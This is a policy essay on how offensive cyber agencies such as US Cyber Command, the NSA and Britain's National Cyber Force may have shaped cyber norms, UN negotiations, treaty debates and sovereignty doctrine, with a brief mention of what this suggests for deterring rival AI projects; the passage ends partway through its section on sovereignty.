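# Offensive cyber agencies and limits on cyber operations: their influence on norms, disclosure rules and doctrine, and what it suggests for AI agreements

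## What offensive cyber agencies do and what a limit would cost them

An offensive cyber agency is a military command or intelligence service whose mission includes breaking into foreign computer networks. Its operators may copy information without damaging the network, which is cyber espionage, or they may disrupt, damage or manipulate a system, which is called an effects operation and includes sabotage. Governments have argued about rules for both since the late 1990s, in United Nations talks, in legal opinions and inside their own bureaucracies, and most of what they have agreed internationally is non-binding.

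Ministers need advice from these agencies' officials, who know more than anyone else in government about what the operations can achieve. But any rule that restricts the operations also restricts the officials' own work. It is hard to establish how much of the rules' weakness comes from the agencies' influence and how much from the ordinary caution of states that distrust each other. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because some strategists want states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, and the same agencies would do much of that work.

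### The agencies

US Cyber Command is the best documented of these agencies. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered its creation in June 2009, and it started work the next year at Fort Meade, Maryland. It shares the campus with the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence (SIGINT) agency, which collects foreign communications and data. One officer runs both, an arrangement known as the dual hat. Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* dates the arrangement to 2004, before the command existed, when the NSA's director also took charge of the Pentagon's small unit for network attack. In its early days the command relied on the NSA for staff, equipment and other resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

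General Joshua Rudd has led both the NSA and Cyber Command since 20 March 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he told senators that this "dual hat" lets him make decisions "at the speed of war". It also means that one person settles the dispute when the NSA wants to keep secretly reading a foreign network and Cyber Command wants to break something in it. Members of Congress have asked since 2010 whether to split the posts. A 2022 study sponsored by the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence favoured keeping them together, on the grounds that two leaders would cost more and achieve less. The public account of that finding comes from General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts when he gave it. The Congressional Research Service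 lists a new study, run outside the Pentagon and the intelligence leadership, as one option for Congress.

Cyber Command's operating arm, the Cyber Mission Force, reached 133 teams and around 6,200 people in 2018, and up to 14 more teams were authorized in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). In the original plan, which Warner reproduces, just over half of the teams (68 of 133) protect networks. The other 65 go after adversaries, support regional commanders or help the teams that do. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit for Congress, also counts headquarters and other aligned units, and puts the total at the end of 2024 at 14,542 personnel and 6,285 contractors. Those additional units also do both offensive and defensive work.

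For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress for $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations. Cyber Command would get $4.1 billion, and the rest would go to other bodies, including the NSA. The trade outlet MeriTalk put the request for all Pentagon cyber activity at nearly $20.5 billion, up from about $15.1 billion the year before, with more than half going to cybersecurity and related work. An assistant secretary of defense, currently Katherine Sutton, provides civilian supervision. Sutton (2026) told the House in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* that she oversees cyber policy and the command's readiness and resources but has no authority over operations.

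The NSA's headcount and budget are secret. According to Intelligence Online, the agency has lost nearly 2,000 staff since Donald Trump returned to office, and in September 2026 Rudd began to reorganize it into five "mission centers". Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that Tailored Access Operations, the agency's recently revived group of elite hackers, would probably go to the center for global intelligence. It was still unclear how the reorganization would affect relations with Cyber Command.

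Britain combines military and intelligence staff in the National Cyber Force, created in 2020. Its people come from the Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory, from GCHQ (the British signals intelligence agency) and from SIS, the service that recruits agents abroad. According to the force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (March 2023), defence and the intelligence agencies will each supply about half of the staff once the force has finished growing. The document gives no staff numbers or budget. The foreign secretary and the defence secretary are jointly responsible for the force, and its operations must satisfy GCHQ's statutory functions.

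Russia, China and Israel publish no comparable figures. Russia divides the work among three services. The GRU (military intelligence) has carried out most of the known sabotage, the SVR (foreign intelligence) mainly spies, and the FSB (domestic security) also breaks into networks abroad.

China formed a military Cyberspace Force in 2024, when it broke up an older support force. It also has a civilian Ministry of State Security, which relies heavily on private contractors.

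Israel's main service is Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of its military intelligence directorate. Press accounts attribute Stuxnet to Unit 8200 and the NSA. The malware, which came to light in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

### From a flaw to an effect

Operators begin by choosing a target and finding a way into its network. They may use a stolen password, a deceptive email or a known flaw that the target has not fixed. Against a well-maintained network, they may need a zero-day, which is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about. Once inside, they plant software or create accounts that let them return. This hidden foothold is called access. They then map the network, collect more passwords and move towards the machines they want to reach, which can take months. Finally, they copy data or cause an effect, such as disabling a machine.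 Both kinds of operation require much the same work until that last step.

Russian operators used infected email attachments to break into three regional Ukrainian power companies at least six months before they cut off electricity in December 2015. They stole staff passwords and studied the control systems. On 23 December they used the passwords and what they had learned to switch off substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. They seem to have needed no zero-day. A defender who had found them that summer would have seen intruders collecting passwords and looking around, and could reasonably have taken them for spies.

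Official definitions differ on which steps in this sequence count as offensive. The British government defines offensive cyber operations as "adding, deleting or manipulating data on systems or networks" to produce some effect, as quoted in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026). That definition doesn't cover simply copying data. The Pentagon, according to GAO, counts both attack and exploitation as offensive operations, and gaining unauthorized access to an adversary's network is enough to qualify. A treaty that banned "offensive operations" without defining them would mean different things to the two governments.

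Officials face the same difficulty when they interpret a rival's behaviour. Sutton told the House that China had moved from traditional espionage to placing disruptive capabilities in American infrastructure ahead of a possible war, citing two Chinese state-sponsored groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Volt Typhoon fits the description well, since it broke into utilities and transport systems that hold little worth stealing. Salt Typhoon, however, became known for collecting call records and messages from telephone companies, which is what SIGINT agencies everywhere try to do. Sutton may have had secret grounds for grouping the two, but an outsider cannot tell from the access alone whether it is meant for espionage or disruption. A Chinese official who found an American foothold in a Chinese telephone network would have the same problem.

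Agencies also lose access when a software maker repairs the flaw, or when the target replaces a machine or changes its passwords. Exposure does more damage, because a defender who finds a piece of malware can publish a sample, and then everyone else can search for it. Cyber Command uses such exposure against its adversaries. Its Cyber National Mission Force, which has about 2,000 people according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, sends teams to hunt for intruders on partner countries' networks. Rudd counted more than two dozen such missions in 2025 and told senators that the malware releases that often follow frustrate the "military and intelligence operations of authoritarian regimes".

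British operators fear the same treatment. "As a general rule we cannot and do not avow cyber operations", the National Cyber Force writes, partly because doing so could help adversaries build better defences. The force also prefers tools that it can reuse against many targets with little tailoring. Reuse is efficient, but losing one flaw or one piece of malware can end access in several places at once. Access is lost unevenly, however, because many owners install patches late or never. Sutton complained that the two Chinese groups had persisted in American networks even after their discovery.

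### Five kinds of limit

A treaty ban is a binding agreement among states to give up a type of cyber operation, such as attacks on power grids. A cyber norm is a shared, usually non-binding expectation of how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2015, UN members endorsed a set of norms, including one that a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of its legal obligations.

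In a legal interpretation, a government states how it thinks existing international law applies, without adding a new rule. For example, it may state whether entering a network in another country without damaging it violates that country's sovereignty.

The other two kinds are domestic. A duty to disclose requires an agency to report the flaws it knows about to the software's maker. The United States has a weaker version, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which officials decide whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for operations. An internal approval rule sets who in government must agree before an operation goes ahead. Under President Obama's 2012 directive, according to Warner, officials were to take the least action necessary and to prefer defence and law enforcement. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had delegated authority, meaning advance permission to approve certain operations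 without a White House decision on each one.

An agency would lose different things under each of them.

| Limit | Targets and tools | Freedom to act | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban | Loses the targets that the ban covers, and the tools built for them | Effects operations become breaches, and espionage may look like one | Effects teams lose part of their purpose; watching for foreign breaches brings new work |
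| Voluntary norm | Keeps its tools; gives up some targets in peacetime | Pays a political price if a rival exposes a breach | Little change |
| Legal interpretation | Under a strict reading, loses networks in countries that have not consented | Lawyers must refuse more operations or find a justification | More legal staff, otherwise little change |
| Duty to disclose flaws | Loses zero-days, and any target that it can reach in no other way | Must act before the repair arrives | Money spent on finding or buying flaws ends up helping defenders |
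| Internal approval rule | Keeps its tools; loses targets that superiors refuse | Must wait, and may lose the access meanwhile | Staff time goes into preparing requests |

Even a ban limited to sabotage would probably affect a SIGINT agency's spying, because both can use the same access to a network. Once states have promised not to sabotage power grids, any foothold in a foreign grid operator's network looks like preparation to break that promise, whatever the intent. The agency would have to leave networks it now reads or accept that its state could be accused of cheating each time a foothold is discovered. Officials who never plan to sabotage anything therefore still have a reason to dislike the ban.

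A government's interpretation of international law can affect operations more directly than a treaty. The National Cyber Force takes legal advice on international law before it approves an operation. If the British government decided that entering foreign computers without damaging them was unlawful, the change would apply to the next operation considered for approval, without a treaty having to be negotiated or signed. It would also matter a good deal in friendly countries, since hackers route their operations through rented or hijacked machines there and an agency pursuing them may want to follow.

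Approval rules delay operations, and access to a target decays over time. Operators who wait several weeks for a decision may find that the flaw they planned to use is gone. The effect is hard to measure from outside. Delay also gives someone the chance to notice that the operation would hit a hospital or spoil another agency's espionage.

Staff and money seem to be what a limit would threaten least, at least for now. In September 2026 Sutton told a conference that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have", meaning that commanders ask for more cyber operations than the force can carry out (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Rudd had already called his forces "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". The command's request for one AI programme rose from $5 million to $138 million in one year (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).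 An agency in that position could lose a whole class of targets and move the teams elsewhere without dismissing anyone. If its officials resist limits, they are probably less worried about their budget than about losing tools and the freedom to use them. This could change if budgets shrank, and it would not hold for a ban on all effects operations.

### Two explanations and the evidence that would separate them

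The agency-interest explanation is that a state resists limits because they would harm its offensive agencies. The state-interest explanation is that the state would resist the limits whatever its agencies wanted, for example because nobody could verify that rivals were complying.

The agency-interest explanation draws on work by political scientists such as Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, who argued in the 1970s that career officials tend to see the national interest in terms of their own organization's central mission, and defend the two together. They may do so sincerely. An official who has spent twenty years breaking into networks has seen the work produce results, but has had much less chance to see what a rule might have prevented.

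Sincere advice is hard to tell apart from institutional defence. In June 2026 a think-tank commission recommended a separate military service for cyber operations, with about 20,000 active-duty personnel. *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a Senate committee voted down an amendment to create one the same month. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former Cyber Command officials oppose a separate service, arguing that the upheaval would harm readiness. They may well be right, but veterans loyal to the existing command would say the same if they were wrong. Four kinds of evidence help to separate sincere advice from institutional defence when the subject is a limit on operations.

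The most direct evidence of influence is a memo, memoir or testimony showing that agency officials asked their government to drop or weaken a rule and that it then did so. Some evidence of a more general influence already exists. Warner, who was US Cyber Command's historian, writes that the command was "by no means a passive medium" for other people's visions, and that its leaders and experience affected the decisions made about it. Keith Alexander pressed for the command's creation as NSA director and then became its first commander. But these examples show influence over the command's own growth, and influence over international rules needs separate proof.

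Because of secrecy, the absence of such documents is weak evidence either way. MacColl and colleagues describe an almost complete lack of primary evidence on British operations, in a volume that the National Cyber Force funded. The volume shows that an offensive agency can help shape a debate about norms without taking part in a negotiation, though it would be unfair to treat the book as lobbying, since the funding is public and the contributors disagree with one another.

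Disagreements between ministries are informative because they show whose position a government chooses. If diplomats or a commerce department want a limit, the offensive agency objects and the government sides with the agency, that supports the agency-interest explanation. Unanimity supports the state-interest explanation, but less strongly, since the agency may have persuaded the others early and in private. How a state arranges its ministries affects what outsiders can see. The British foreign secretary oversees the diplomats who negotiate cyber norms and also shares responsibility for the National Cyber Force, so a dispute between the two interests can arise and be settled within one minister's office. In Washington, the dispute would be between departments and more likely to leak.

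The agencies' founding dates can help show whether they influenced their governments' positions on limits. Cyber Command began work in 2010, its teams reached full strength in 2018, and the National Cyber Force followed in 2020. If a government opposed a limit years before it had much capability to protect, pressure from one of these new agencies probably doesn't explain its position, although the NSA and GCHQ are far older and need separate treatment. If its position hardened soon after it gained a new command or tool, that would suggest agency influence. However, rival states were building up their own forces in the same years, so a change of position after 2010 could equally be a response to them.

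The state might have acted the same way without the agency's influence. The best available comparison is with states that have no large offensive agency. If they reject the same limits for the same reasons, the agencies are not needed to explain the rejection. It also matters whether the stated objection is sound. The most common objection concerns verification, and its soundness is hard to judge separately from the agency's self-interest, because a government that wants to know whether it could detect a rival's violations will usually ask its SIGINT agency. That agency's officials stand to lose from the limit, but they may still be right that nobody could enforce it.

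## Treaty proposals and UN talks: why no binding limit exists

Russia brought the idea of a binding limit to the United Nations in September 1998. Its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the Secretary-General that "information weapons" could do as much damage as weapons of mass destruction, and in its first draft resolution Russia raised the possibility of banning the most dangerous of them. In December the General Assembly adopted a milder text without a vote, asking member states for their views on threats and on possible principles.

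The United States replied in 1999 that it was too early for principles and that governments should study the subject first. That year the Pentagon's general counsel issued a long assessment of the law on information operations, the military's term at the time. The lawyers saw no particularly good reason to support negotiations on new treaty obligations in most of the relevant areas, with cooperation against crime as the main exception. Defence bodies have rarely taken a public position on a cyber treaty. This one matched what American diplomats were telling the UN, but that doesn't show that the lawyers persuaded them. Cyber Command would not exist for another eleven years, so any institutional pressure must have come from older bodies such as the NSA and the Pentagon's own staff.

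### The expert groups

The Assembly then gave the subject to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, which met in private and needed unanimity to issue a substantive report. The first group had members from 15 states, and the fifth had members from 25. The first group failed to agree in 2005. From that year until 2008, the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution. Under President Obama, it co-sponsored a softened version in 2010. The second group reported in the summer of 2010 and recommended further talks on norms.

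The United States therefore became more open to talks just as Cyber Command was starting work, which is the opposite of what the agency-interest explanation would predict. But it had agreed to discuss only voluntary norms and how existing law applies, and it still did not want a treaty.

The groups' reports list the experts and their posts. The American member from 2009 to 2017 was Michele Markoff of the State Department. The British member in 2009–10 came from CESG, then the defensive arm of GCHQ responsible for protecting government communications, so an official of a signals intelligence agency did help negotiate one of these texts. The lists leave out the advisers and the officials at home who approved the wording. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies take part when the US government clears such positions among its departments, but those exchanges are not public. The public record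 contains almost nothing about who asked for a given phrase or removed one.

The best-known public remark by a commander was friendly to talks. On 3 June 2010, two weeks after taking charge of Cyber Command, General Keith Alexander was asked about Russia's proposals at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said that they were perhaps a starting point for international debate, to be held at levels above his own. He endorsed no text, and a general new to his post had good reason to leave diplomacy to the president. Stuxnet had by then already wrecked Iranian centrifuges, although the public did not yet know of it. Still, Alexander, who also headed the NSA, could have called a treaty a bad idea and chose not to, which is modest evidence against the picture of an agency that fights every limit.

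### What the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure leaves free

In 2015 the fourth group agreed on eleven voluntary norms. *Resetting cyber relations with the United States* (Pawlak and Painter, 2026) calls the United States a principal architect of the UN framework that includes these norms. Chris Painter was the State Department's senior cyber diplomat when the norms were agreed, so he has an interest in that judgment, but the history of the critical infrastructure norm supports it. In a speech in Seoul in May 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry proposed that no country should conduct or knowingly support online activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or impedes its use.

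The following month, the experts agreed on a similar norm, under which a state should not conduct or knowingly support such activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". Kerry's version had applied to any intentional damage, but the added phrase about international law limits the norm to damage that the law already forbids. Elsewhere in the report, the experts said that the norms do not restrict otherwise lawful conduct. They did not add the phrase to a neighbouring norm against harming other countries' computer emergency response teams.

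An operations planner could easily work within this text. In a war, a power station that supplies an enemy air base may be a lawful military target, in which case the norm would not protect it. Short of war, a government could argue that its sabotage was a lawful response to an earlier wrong. It could also dispute that the target was critical infrastructure, since states draw up their own lists. Stuxnet's makers, for example, could have claimed that an enrichment plant provided no service to the Iranian public, or that they were acting in self-defence. Because the norm concerns damage and impairment, an agency may also enter a foreign grid operator's network, map it and keep its access ready for years without clearly breaching the norm.

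Much then depends on what international law forbids. Governments disagree about this, especially about whether entering a foreign network without permission violates sovereignty.

The restriction to peacetime comes from American officials, not from the norm's wording. They described the whole set as norms for peacetime, reasoning that the law of armed conflict governs operations in war. The norm's legal condition would permit the attack on the power station in the example even without this restriction. But the restriction affects how governments read the norms, because an official who believes that they lapse in wartime will not consult them when a war begins.

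The group met in private and published no drafts, so it is unclear who asked for the legal condition. A military that wanted to keep power grids on its target list would have had a clear motive, and the contrast with the norm on emergency response teams suggests that one may have been behind it. But Russia, China and the other members had militaries too, and any foreign ministry's lawyers might object to a voluntary norm that seemed to forbid lawful acts. Five months after the group's report appeared, Russian operators cut off electricity in western Ukraine, so Russia does not seem to have treated even the broadest reading of the norm as an obstacle.

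### What Washington and Beijing agreed to stop

The other important text of 2015 came out of direct talks between the United States and China. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property with the intent of giving its companies a competitive advantage. The two governments did not sign a treaty. The United States had threatened sanctions shortly before the visit, and Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's police and civilian intelligence services, had spent several days in Washington discussing the terms.

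Whether an intrusion breaches the understanding depends on the "intent" behind it. Chinese operators may copy the plans of an American fighter aircraft so that China's air force can learn how to shoot it down, but they breach the understanding if they give the same files to a state-owned aircraft maker to help it win export orders. The intrusion looks the same to the victim in both cases, and the victim can usually tell them apart only by learning who received the files. The understanding did not restrict any other state espionage.

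This promise required little change from the NSA. A presidential directive of January 2014 already barred American agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to help American firms, and the United States said it never did this. China, however, was agreeing to stop something its services did on a large scale. Critics said that the distinction between spying to help domestic firms and other spying suited a country whose companies were ahead. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had also shown the NSA spying on foreign firms such as Brazil's Petrobras. The US government replied that it had other reasons for spying on companies.

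James Clapper, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, publicly defended the exception. Earlier that year, the government had discovered that Chinese hackers had copied the personnel files of more than 20 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. When senators asked Clapper about retaliation four days after the understanding, he said that people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks and that both nations engaged in this kind of espionage. He also said he doubted the understanding would work.

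The country's senior intelligence official told legislators that a very damaging theft was fair play because his own agencies did the same. This is better evidence of an intelligence interest than anything in the expert groups' reports, but it isn't proof, since he was defending a boundary the president had already drawn. Nobody has produced a document in which the NSA asks for that boundary, though the agency would hardly have needed to ask when the rule was already in force at home.

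The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions into companies had fallen steeply, although the decline had begun before the understanding and coincided with a reorganization of the Chinese military. In late 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the terms of the understanding.

*The New York Times* reported shortly before the visit that the two sides were discussing a promise not to be the first to cripple each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In the end they only welcomed the UN experts' report, and neither government has explained why they went no further.

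### The breakdown of 2017

The fifth expert group collapsed in June 2017 over whether its report should confirm that particular bodies of law apply to cyber operations, not because Western governments refused a limit. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm this for the right of self-defence, the law on countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to a wrong) and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Cuba's expert objected publicly that such a text would legitimize war in cyberspace. Markoff replied that governments which would not affirm these rules apparently believed themselves free to act without limits.

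Both had a point. Humanitarian law restricts attackers by requiring them to spare civilians and civilian objects, while self-defence and countermeasures give a victim grounds for operations that would otherwise be illegal. A government with a new cyber command could reasonably want both sets of rules on record, but so could one that merely feared attack. The public argument was between diplomats, and it doesn't show whether the Pentagon had insisted on the self-defence language.

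The disagreement has hardly changed since. In July 2026 Cuba was still arguing that applying humanitarian law automatically would equate a cyberattack with a military attack and so open the way to self-defence, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Cuba wants a binding treaty instead. China and Venezuela also want one, and they too urged caution about humanitarian law. The main advocates of a new treaty are therefore among those resisting the existing law that would most directly restrain a military cyber unit in wartime.

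### The open working groups and the permanent forum

After 2017 the Assembly set up both a sixth expert group, which the United States wanted, and an Open-Ended Working Group, which Russia proposed and all member states could join. Each group agreed on a report in 2021. A second working group then held eleven sessions and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025.

The report created no new obligations. It describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, as IISD, a sustainable development institute that follows UN meetings, noted. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* welcomed the outcome partly because it avoided treaty negotiations, which a small coalition led by Russia had pushed for. Several governments were unhappy with how little the report still said about existing law. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position*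 (2025), Australia regretted that negotiators had deleted a reference to a Red Cross resolution on cyber operations in war, and Brazil wanted a fuller treatment of humanitarian law. Cuba, by contrast, warned against forcing the notion that humanitarian law applies. Because these reports are adopted by consensus, any government can block one, so they keep only language that no government strongly opposes.

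The working group's main product was a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the Assembly established. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls it the UN's first permanent body on the subject and observes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to devise norms. The body has spent most of its first year on procedure. In March, delegates agreed that it would take all its decisions by consensus. An organizational session that month ended without an agreed agenda after Iran and Russia asked for changes (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). Delegates adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 on 20 July, at the opening of the first full session.

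Eight states objected to accrediting various outside organizations, and the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, told the United Nations meeting that her consultations had not changed their minds. Britain complained that the objections had kept out University of Exeter scholars who had written a handbook on the law. Two thematic groups will do the detailed work, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping states build up their defences, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Their first meetings are due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Egypt, Thailand and others had wanted a separate group on international law but did not get one.

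Russia is still proposing a treaty. It told the July session that only a binding text could guarantee compliance and remove differences of interpretation, and it offered its own draft concept for a convention. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that supports the proposal, describes progress towards binding obligations as the new body's most important function. Russia and Iran both cited the UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in October 2025, as proof that governments see a need for new treaties. But that convention mainly helps police forces pursue criminals. It places few limits on a state's own hackers, so governments could accept it without giving up any intelligence or military operation.

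Britain's contribution came closest to defending the agencies' work. Its delegate said that states have the right to use cyber capabilities within international law, as they do in other domains. That position suits the National Cyber Force, but it would be unremarkable from a government without one. As with the expert groups, outsiders see the position but rarely learn who drafted it. Kiribati was an exception, because its delegate said that the delegation had only three people and that the officer who would write the country's legal position was in the room, doing several other jobs.

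### The silence about espionage

More than forty delegations spoke in the morning debate on international law on 22 July, and none raised espionage. Governments have traditionally kept intelligence out of both international law and diplomacy because they all spy, none wants to justify it, and a spy who copied a document usually did limited harm. Dennis Broeders, a scholar of cyber diplomacy, sees a growing danger in this habit. Intelligence agencies are more prominent than militaries in cyberspace, and in *Cyber Intelligence and International Security* he argues that many of their operations are now digital covert action, which includes sabotage, subversion and information operations, rather than classic espionage.

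On this account, governments' silence about espionage now extends to sabotage when an intelligence service carries it out. The boldest services test how far they can go, and because other governments do not say where the limit lies, each operation pushes it a little further. Broeders names four changes that make this silence harder to defend: agencies work on a much larger scale, their actions are more ambiguous, there are far more systems to attack, and the resulting insecurity trickles down. He expects some states to keep pushing the limit unless others start to discuss "guardrails" for intelligence activity.

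The SolarWinds operation illustrates the first two changes. In 2020 Russia's SVR hid malicious code in a software update that about 18,000 organizations installed, then spied on a small fraction of them. Most governments would call that espionage, but the same access could have let the intruders damage many of those networks, and a victim could not have known in advance whether they would.

The norms contain no exemption for intelligence services. If the SVR or the NSA intentionally blacked out a city in breach of international law, it would violate the 2015 norm just as an army would. Governments also publicly blame foreign services for sabotage, as the United States and Britain did in 2018 over NotPetya, malware that the GRU released in Ukraine and that spread worldwide. The norms' silence on intelligence services therefore gives sabotage no legal immunity, but it gives much more protection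 to the months of preparation beforehand, when an agency can describe its access as espionage and other governments hesitate to object because they hold similar access themselves.

If agencies influence the talks anywhere, they are likely to do so on espionage, where they don't have to win an argument because nobody raises the subject. But this silence suits any government that wants foreign secrets, even one with a quite small intelligence service, so state interests would also explain it.

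### Why a treaty might fail on its merits

In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) explain the absence of a treaty without mentioning bureaucratic interests. They were research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, so they were professionally close to the institutions a treaty would bind. Their argument has to be judged on its reasoning, most of which is sound.

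The first obstacle to a binding limit is measurement, because an arms control agreement needs some idea of how strong each side is. Inspectors can count warheads, but code can be copied or rewritten after its owner claims to have destroyed it. A cyber weapon also depends on its target's software and on access to that target, so it may work against only one. Two states with the same number of tools could therefore have very unequal power. Skill may be easier to assess, but a treaty can hardly limit how skilled people are, and many of the most skilled work for private companies.

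Cyber technology also changes too fast for treaties to be easily kept current. Nuclear innovations took years and rivals could often see them coming, so governments had time to adjust their agreements. New methods of cyberattack can appear with little or no warning. Negotiators might ban a technique that is obsolete by the time the treaty enters into force, or restrict something that their own defenders turn out to need.

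Verification is the hardest problem. If states banned malware built to damage power grids, inspectors would need to search all of a government's networks, because someone could write the malware on any computer. No government would allow that, because the inspectors would learn where its networks were weak, and their own government could use the knowledge to break in.

During the Cold War, states relied on national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and intelligence) to check compliance with arms control treaties. A satellite can photograph a missile silo from a distance, but the cyber equivalent is breaking into the other side's networks. A government that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether its purpose is to check compliance, steal secrets or prepare an attack, and it may respond as though an attack were coming. A treaty intended to reduce the danger of conflict would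 then give states a new reason to break into each other's most sensitive systems.

The last problem is enforcement. The victim of a breach must work out who was responsible, be confident enough to act, and persuade the treaty's other parties, some of which will lack the means to check. Borghard and Lonergan acknowledge that attribution has improved. But the victim may discover a breach long after it happened, and by then may lack suitable network access to respond in kind. Sanctions or military force are possible, but a proportionate punishment for purely virtual damage is hard to choose.

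Two further objections strengthen the case. The first is that states disagree about definitions. Russia has long used the term "information security", which in its drafts covers the content of communications as well as the safety of networks. Western governments feared that such a treaty would help authoritarian states justify censorship, a fear they could have even without cyber weapons of their own. States haven't settled even basic terms. In July 2026 Cuba was still asking for an agreed definition of a cyber incident, and the British and American definitions of an offensive operation differ.

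The other objection is that a treaty would bind only those who comply. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, argued in 2011 that legal restrictions on cyberwar would constrain the United States but not its adversaries. Military lawyers vet American operations, Congress can ask about them, and officials sometimes leak. A government without such checks could sign the same treaty and continue its operations in secret. Diplomats make similar arguments. France, referring to Russia, told the July session that the keenest advocates of a new treaty were the ones violating existing law.

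The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives this argument some support. It has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. But the convention is also evidence against the view that verification must come first, because the United States and many other countries signed it knowing they could not check compliance. They judged that a ban was still worth having, and governments could make the same judgment about a narrow class of cyber operations.

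Some limits are also much harder to verify than others. The verification problem is nearly enough to rule out a cap on arsenals or a ban on developing malware, but it is a weaker objection to a ban on particular acts, such as disabling hospitals. People can tell that a hospital's computers have stopped working without searching a military network, and investigators have identified the people behind several large attacks with considerable confidence. They would still make mistakes, and some violators would escape. A ban on keeping access in hospital or grid networks would fall between the two, because defenders can find an intruder's access but can seldom establish its purpose.

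Borghard and Lonergan recommend confidence-building measures instead of a treaty, and the UN has had more success with these. Its members have set up a directory of contacts whom governments can reach during an incident, which doesn't require any state to give up targets or tools. Russia is dissatisfied with voluntary norms but wants to improve the directory.

### What is left for the agencies to explain

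Other factors could explain the lack of a treaty even without the agencies' influence. The United States opposed one before it had a cyber command, and there are good practical objections to most versions. States with little or no offensive capability to protect are also reluctant. Kiribati, which described itself as having no army to speak of and no capacity to retaliate, asked the July session for patience on new binding obligations. Ireland called such obligations premature. Ukraine, which has suffered perhaps more sabotage than any other country, opposed any new rules and asked for existing ones to be enforced.

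The comparison is imperfect because these governments had different reasons. Kiribati's delegate wanted lawyers first and recalled that three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken up nearly all her delegation's capacity. Ireland saw no significant gaps in the law. None of the morning's speakers based their case on verification, the objection that experts find most persuasive, though defence ministries may press it in private while diplomats offer more agreeable arguments. Countries such as Brazil accepted that specific binding obligations might one day be needed, which shows that outright opposition was not the only reasonable position.

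Governments with offensive cyber agencies have taken both sides on whether a treaty is needed. Israel, whose Unit 8200 is among the most capable in the world, opposed a new legal instrument and warned against automatically applying rules from the physical world to cyberspace. Russia and China, which also have large offensive services, called for a treaty.

Agency influence is more plausible in the exceptions. The 2015 texts did not prohibit espionage, gaining access to systems for later use, or lawful sabotage, which together make up most of what a professional service wants to do. The United States did accept a clear prohibition on theft for commercial gain, but its agencies said they did not do this anyway. Clapper, then an intelligence chief, defended the largest of these exceptions in public testimony. We would expect this pattern if agencies could veto wording that hurt them, but governments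 that valued the operations for their own sake would have produced it too. No published document shows an agency obtaining a change to a UN text.

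## Sovereignty in cyberspace: how operational lawyers shaped legal positions

The UN's expert groups agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, but they did not settle whether a state breaks it merely by interfering with computers in another country without permission. Unlike diplomats, who can postpone that question, lawyers who review military cyber operations have to answer it, at least provisionally, before an operation starts. Some of the most influential answers have come from these lawyers.

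Both sides of the dispute accept two prohibitions. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, which in cyberspace covers at least operations that kill, injure or cause significant destruction. Customary law, meaning practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it, also forbids intervention. One state may not coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy.

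Most cyber operations fall short of both, and lawyers disagree about whether anything else restricts them. Some hold that sovereignty is a rule, so a state can break the law simply by infringing on another state's territory. Others hold that sovereignty is only a principle, which underlies the two prohibitions but forbids nothing beyond them.

### A server abroad under each reading

Suppose a terrorist group keeps its propaganda on a rented server in a friendly country. Without asking the host government, Cyber Command's operators get in with a stolen password and switch the server off. The data centre's staff restart it the next day, and nothing needs replacing.

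If sovereignty is only a principle, the operation breaks no international law. It causes no injury or destruction, so it isn't a use of force, and it doesn't push the host government into any decision, so it isn't intervention. The operators may well have committed a crime under the host country's law, as spies do, and the host government can protest or expel diplomats.

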